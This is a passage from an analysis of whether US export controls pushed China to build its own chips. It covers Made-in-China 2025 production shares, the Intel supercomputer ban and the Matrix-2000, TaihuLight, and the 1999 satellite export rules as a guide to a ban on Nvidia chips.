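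Chinese companies could buy almost any foreign chip they wanted in 2014, so the bans that began in 2018 cannot explain this large increase in spending. The increase is some of the strongest evidence that Beijing will fund a domestic chip industry whether or not foreign chips are on sale. It is weaker evidence of how hard Chinese companies will try to use that industry's products.

The funds also paid for purchases of foreign companies. Before 2014, Chinese firms had made only six acquisitions of American chip companies, worth $214 million in total. By 2016, the value of completed deals had reached $8.1 billion. The US government then began blocking such purchases, including a 2017 bid for the chip designer Lattice. China was therefore losing one route to foreign technology, though it could still buy the chips themselves.

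At first, the new money changed China's dependence on imports very little. According to IC Insights' *China to Fall Far Short of its "Made-in-China 2025" Goal* (2020), factories in China made 15.1% of the chips the country bought in 2014 and 15.7% in 2019. The share seems to have grown faster before the plan, from 10.2% in 2010 (Shen, in *China to fall far short of IC self-sufficiency goal by 2025*). However, IC Insights (2019) put it at 12.6% for 2013. A rise of 2.5 points between 2013 and 2014 is suspiciously large, and IC Insights may have revised its method between editions.

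Even these percentages overstate Chinese companies' share, because foreign firms such as Samsung, Intel and TSMC owned most of the production. IC Insights' *Can We Believe The Hype About China's Domestic IC Production Plans?* (2019) calculates that companies headquartered in China made $6.5 billion of chips in 2018, or 4.2% of what the country bought.

Four years is a short time in this industry, and some of the factories planned in 2014 had not opened by 2018. The slow start does not prove that the plan would have failed without export controls. However, VerWey expected the plan to fall short, and in a companion paper cited a lack of skilled people and intense foreign competition. Export controls later removed part of that competition.

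### What restriction may have added

Factories in China made 15.9% of the chips the country bought in 2020, up less than 6 percentage points from 2010. By 2025 the share was about 30%, roughly 10 points above the 19.4% that IC Insights had forecast.

Those 10 points are a very rough guide to what the restrictions added. The 2025 figure comes from a different source, which may count production differently. Some of the difference may come from growing subsidies and from factories planned under the 2014 programme, which were operating by then. The forecast may also have been too pessimistic. On the other hand, IC Insights made it after Washington had restricted Huawei and SMIC, so it may already reflect some of the restrictions' effect.

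The behaviour of Chinese buyers is better evidence that restriction mattered. CSIS's *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel* describes self-sufficiency as an industrial policy goal before 2018 and a national security priority afterwards. The turning point was an American ban in April 2018 on sales to ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company. By May 2021, more than 800 employees of the memory maker YMTC had reportedly worked full time for two years to remove American suppliers from its supply chain. Beijing had offered money for such work since 2014, but chipmakers showed much less interest while they trusted their foreign suppliers.

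Huawei was an exception. In late 2018 it and Apple were the only companies selling phones with 7-nanometre processors, and both had designed their own. Huawei had developed its processor while it could still buy American ones, so open sales of finished chips did not stop a rich and capable customer from replacing them. Huawei was able to do this because it had open access to American design software and to TSMC's factories, which manufactured the chips.

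### Intel processors and Chinese supercomputers

In 2013 a Chinese machine called Tianhe-2 became the world's fastest supercomputer, using Intel processors. Its operators planned to replace some of these with a newer Intel chip, Knights Landing, and pass 100 petaflops in 2016, according to TOP500's *China Will Deploy Exascale Prototype This Year*. (A petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations per second.)

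Intel said in The Register's *US govt bans Intel from selling chips to China's supercomputer boffins* (2015) that the Commerce Department told it in August 2014 that it needed a licence to sell chips for Chinese supercomputers, then refused to grant one. In February 2015 the department put the university that had built the Tianhe-2 supercomputer and three supercomputing centres on the Entity List. American officials said China was using Tianhe-2 for work on nuclear explosives.

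In June 2016 China introduced Sunway TaihuLight, a supercomputer built with Chinese processors. It set a record of 93 petaflops on the standard test, nearly three times the speed of Tianhe-2. Feldman (2016), in *China Tops Supercomputer Rankings with New 93-Petaflop Machine*, writes that the ban probably did not affect its schedule, because the designers had already chosen a Chinese processor. The same organisation had built a smaller supercomputer with an earlier version of that processor in 2011. These dates do not support the claim, often made by critics of export controls, that TaihuLight proves the ban backfired.

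TaihuLight is better evidence that China develops substitutes without a ban. The United States did not add the Wuxi centre that houses it to the Entity List until 2021, six years after listing other Chinese supercomputing centres. TaihuLight's designers chose a Chinese chip while other Chinese centres were still using Intel's. But they worked for the state and could put self-reliance ahead of cost and convenience. An internet company with a product to launch would probably have bought from Intel.

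The ban mainly affected Tianhe-2. Without the Intel chips, the university built its own, the Matrix-2000, which could perform about 2.5 trillion calculations per second, according to TOP500's *Tianhe-2 Supercomputer Being Upgraded to 95 Petaflops*. That was more than twice as fast as the Intel chip it replaced and about 80% as fast as TaihuLight's processor, which Feldman considers equal to Knights Landing. HPCwire's *China's Tianhe-2A Will Use Proprietary Accelerator, Boast 94 Petaflops Peak* (2017) reported that the upgrade was a quarter complete in September 2017 and due to finish that November. The ban thus delayed one machine by a year or more and led China to develop a chip nearly as good as Knights Landing.

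Even the Matrix-2000 was not purely a response to the ban, since WikiChip reports that planning for it began earlier. The record fits well with the view of Steve Conway, an analyst quoted in CIO's *China builds world's fastest supercomputer without U.S. chips*, that China was already determined to move to its own processors and that the ban strengthened its resolve.

Replacing an older AI accelerator today is harder because it requires far more chips and more advanced manufacturing tools. TaihuLight needed about 41,000 processors, while Huawei expects to make 1.5 million accelerators in 2026. Chinese factories could make TaihuLight's chip at 28 nanometres, according to a report by the National Security Agency and the Department of Energy, so its designers did not need the most advanced tools. The Intel ban also covered a new product and applied to four named buyers, whereas a ban on the H200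 would cover an older product and affect every Chinese AI company.

### Satellites and lost market share

In 1999 the United States moved commercial communications satellites onto its list of munitions, which has much stricter export rules. Congress had ordered the change after American manufacturers helped Chinese engineers investigate failed rocket launches. The new rules also covered components and applied to sales to allies as well as to China. A European manufacturer, now called Thales Alenia Space, responded by offering satellites without the restricted American parts, so customers could launch them on Chinese rockets.

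The American industry often said that its share of the world satellite market fell from about 73% in 1995 to about 25% in 2005. Estimates based on total manufacturing revenue show a smaller fall, from just over 60% in the late 1990s to around 40%. The first comparison starts four years before the rules changed, so it may include an earlier decline. European manufacturers were also improving, and the collapse of the telecoms boom after 2000 cut orders everywhere. Only a few dozen large commercial satellites were ordered each year, so a handful of contracts could change the shares considerably.

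Starting in 2013, Congress allowed the government to relax the rules, except for exports to China. By then foreign competitors had had more than a decade to win customers.

The satellite makers' losses are a poor guide to what Nvidia would lose from a ban on selling older chips in China. Satellite buyers in Canada and France had reason to avoid American suppliers, but Nvidia can still sell to customers in both countries. American toolmakers are in a position closer to the satellite makers', because Dutch and Japanese firms can offer alternatives to many of their machines. If Washington applied its rules to any foreign tool with American parts, as the MATCH Act proposes, those firms would have the same reason European satellite makers had to design their products without American parts.
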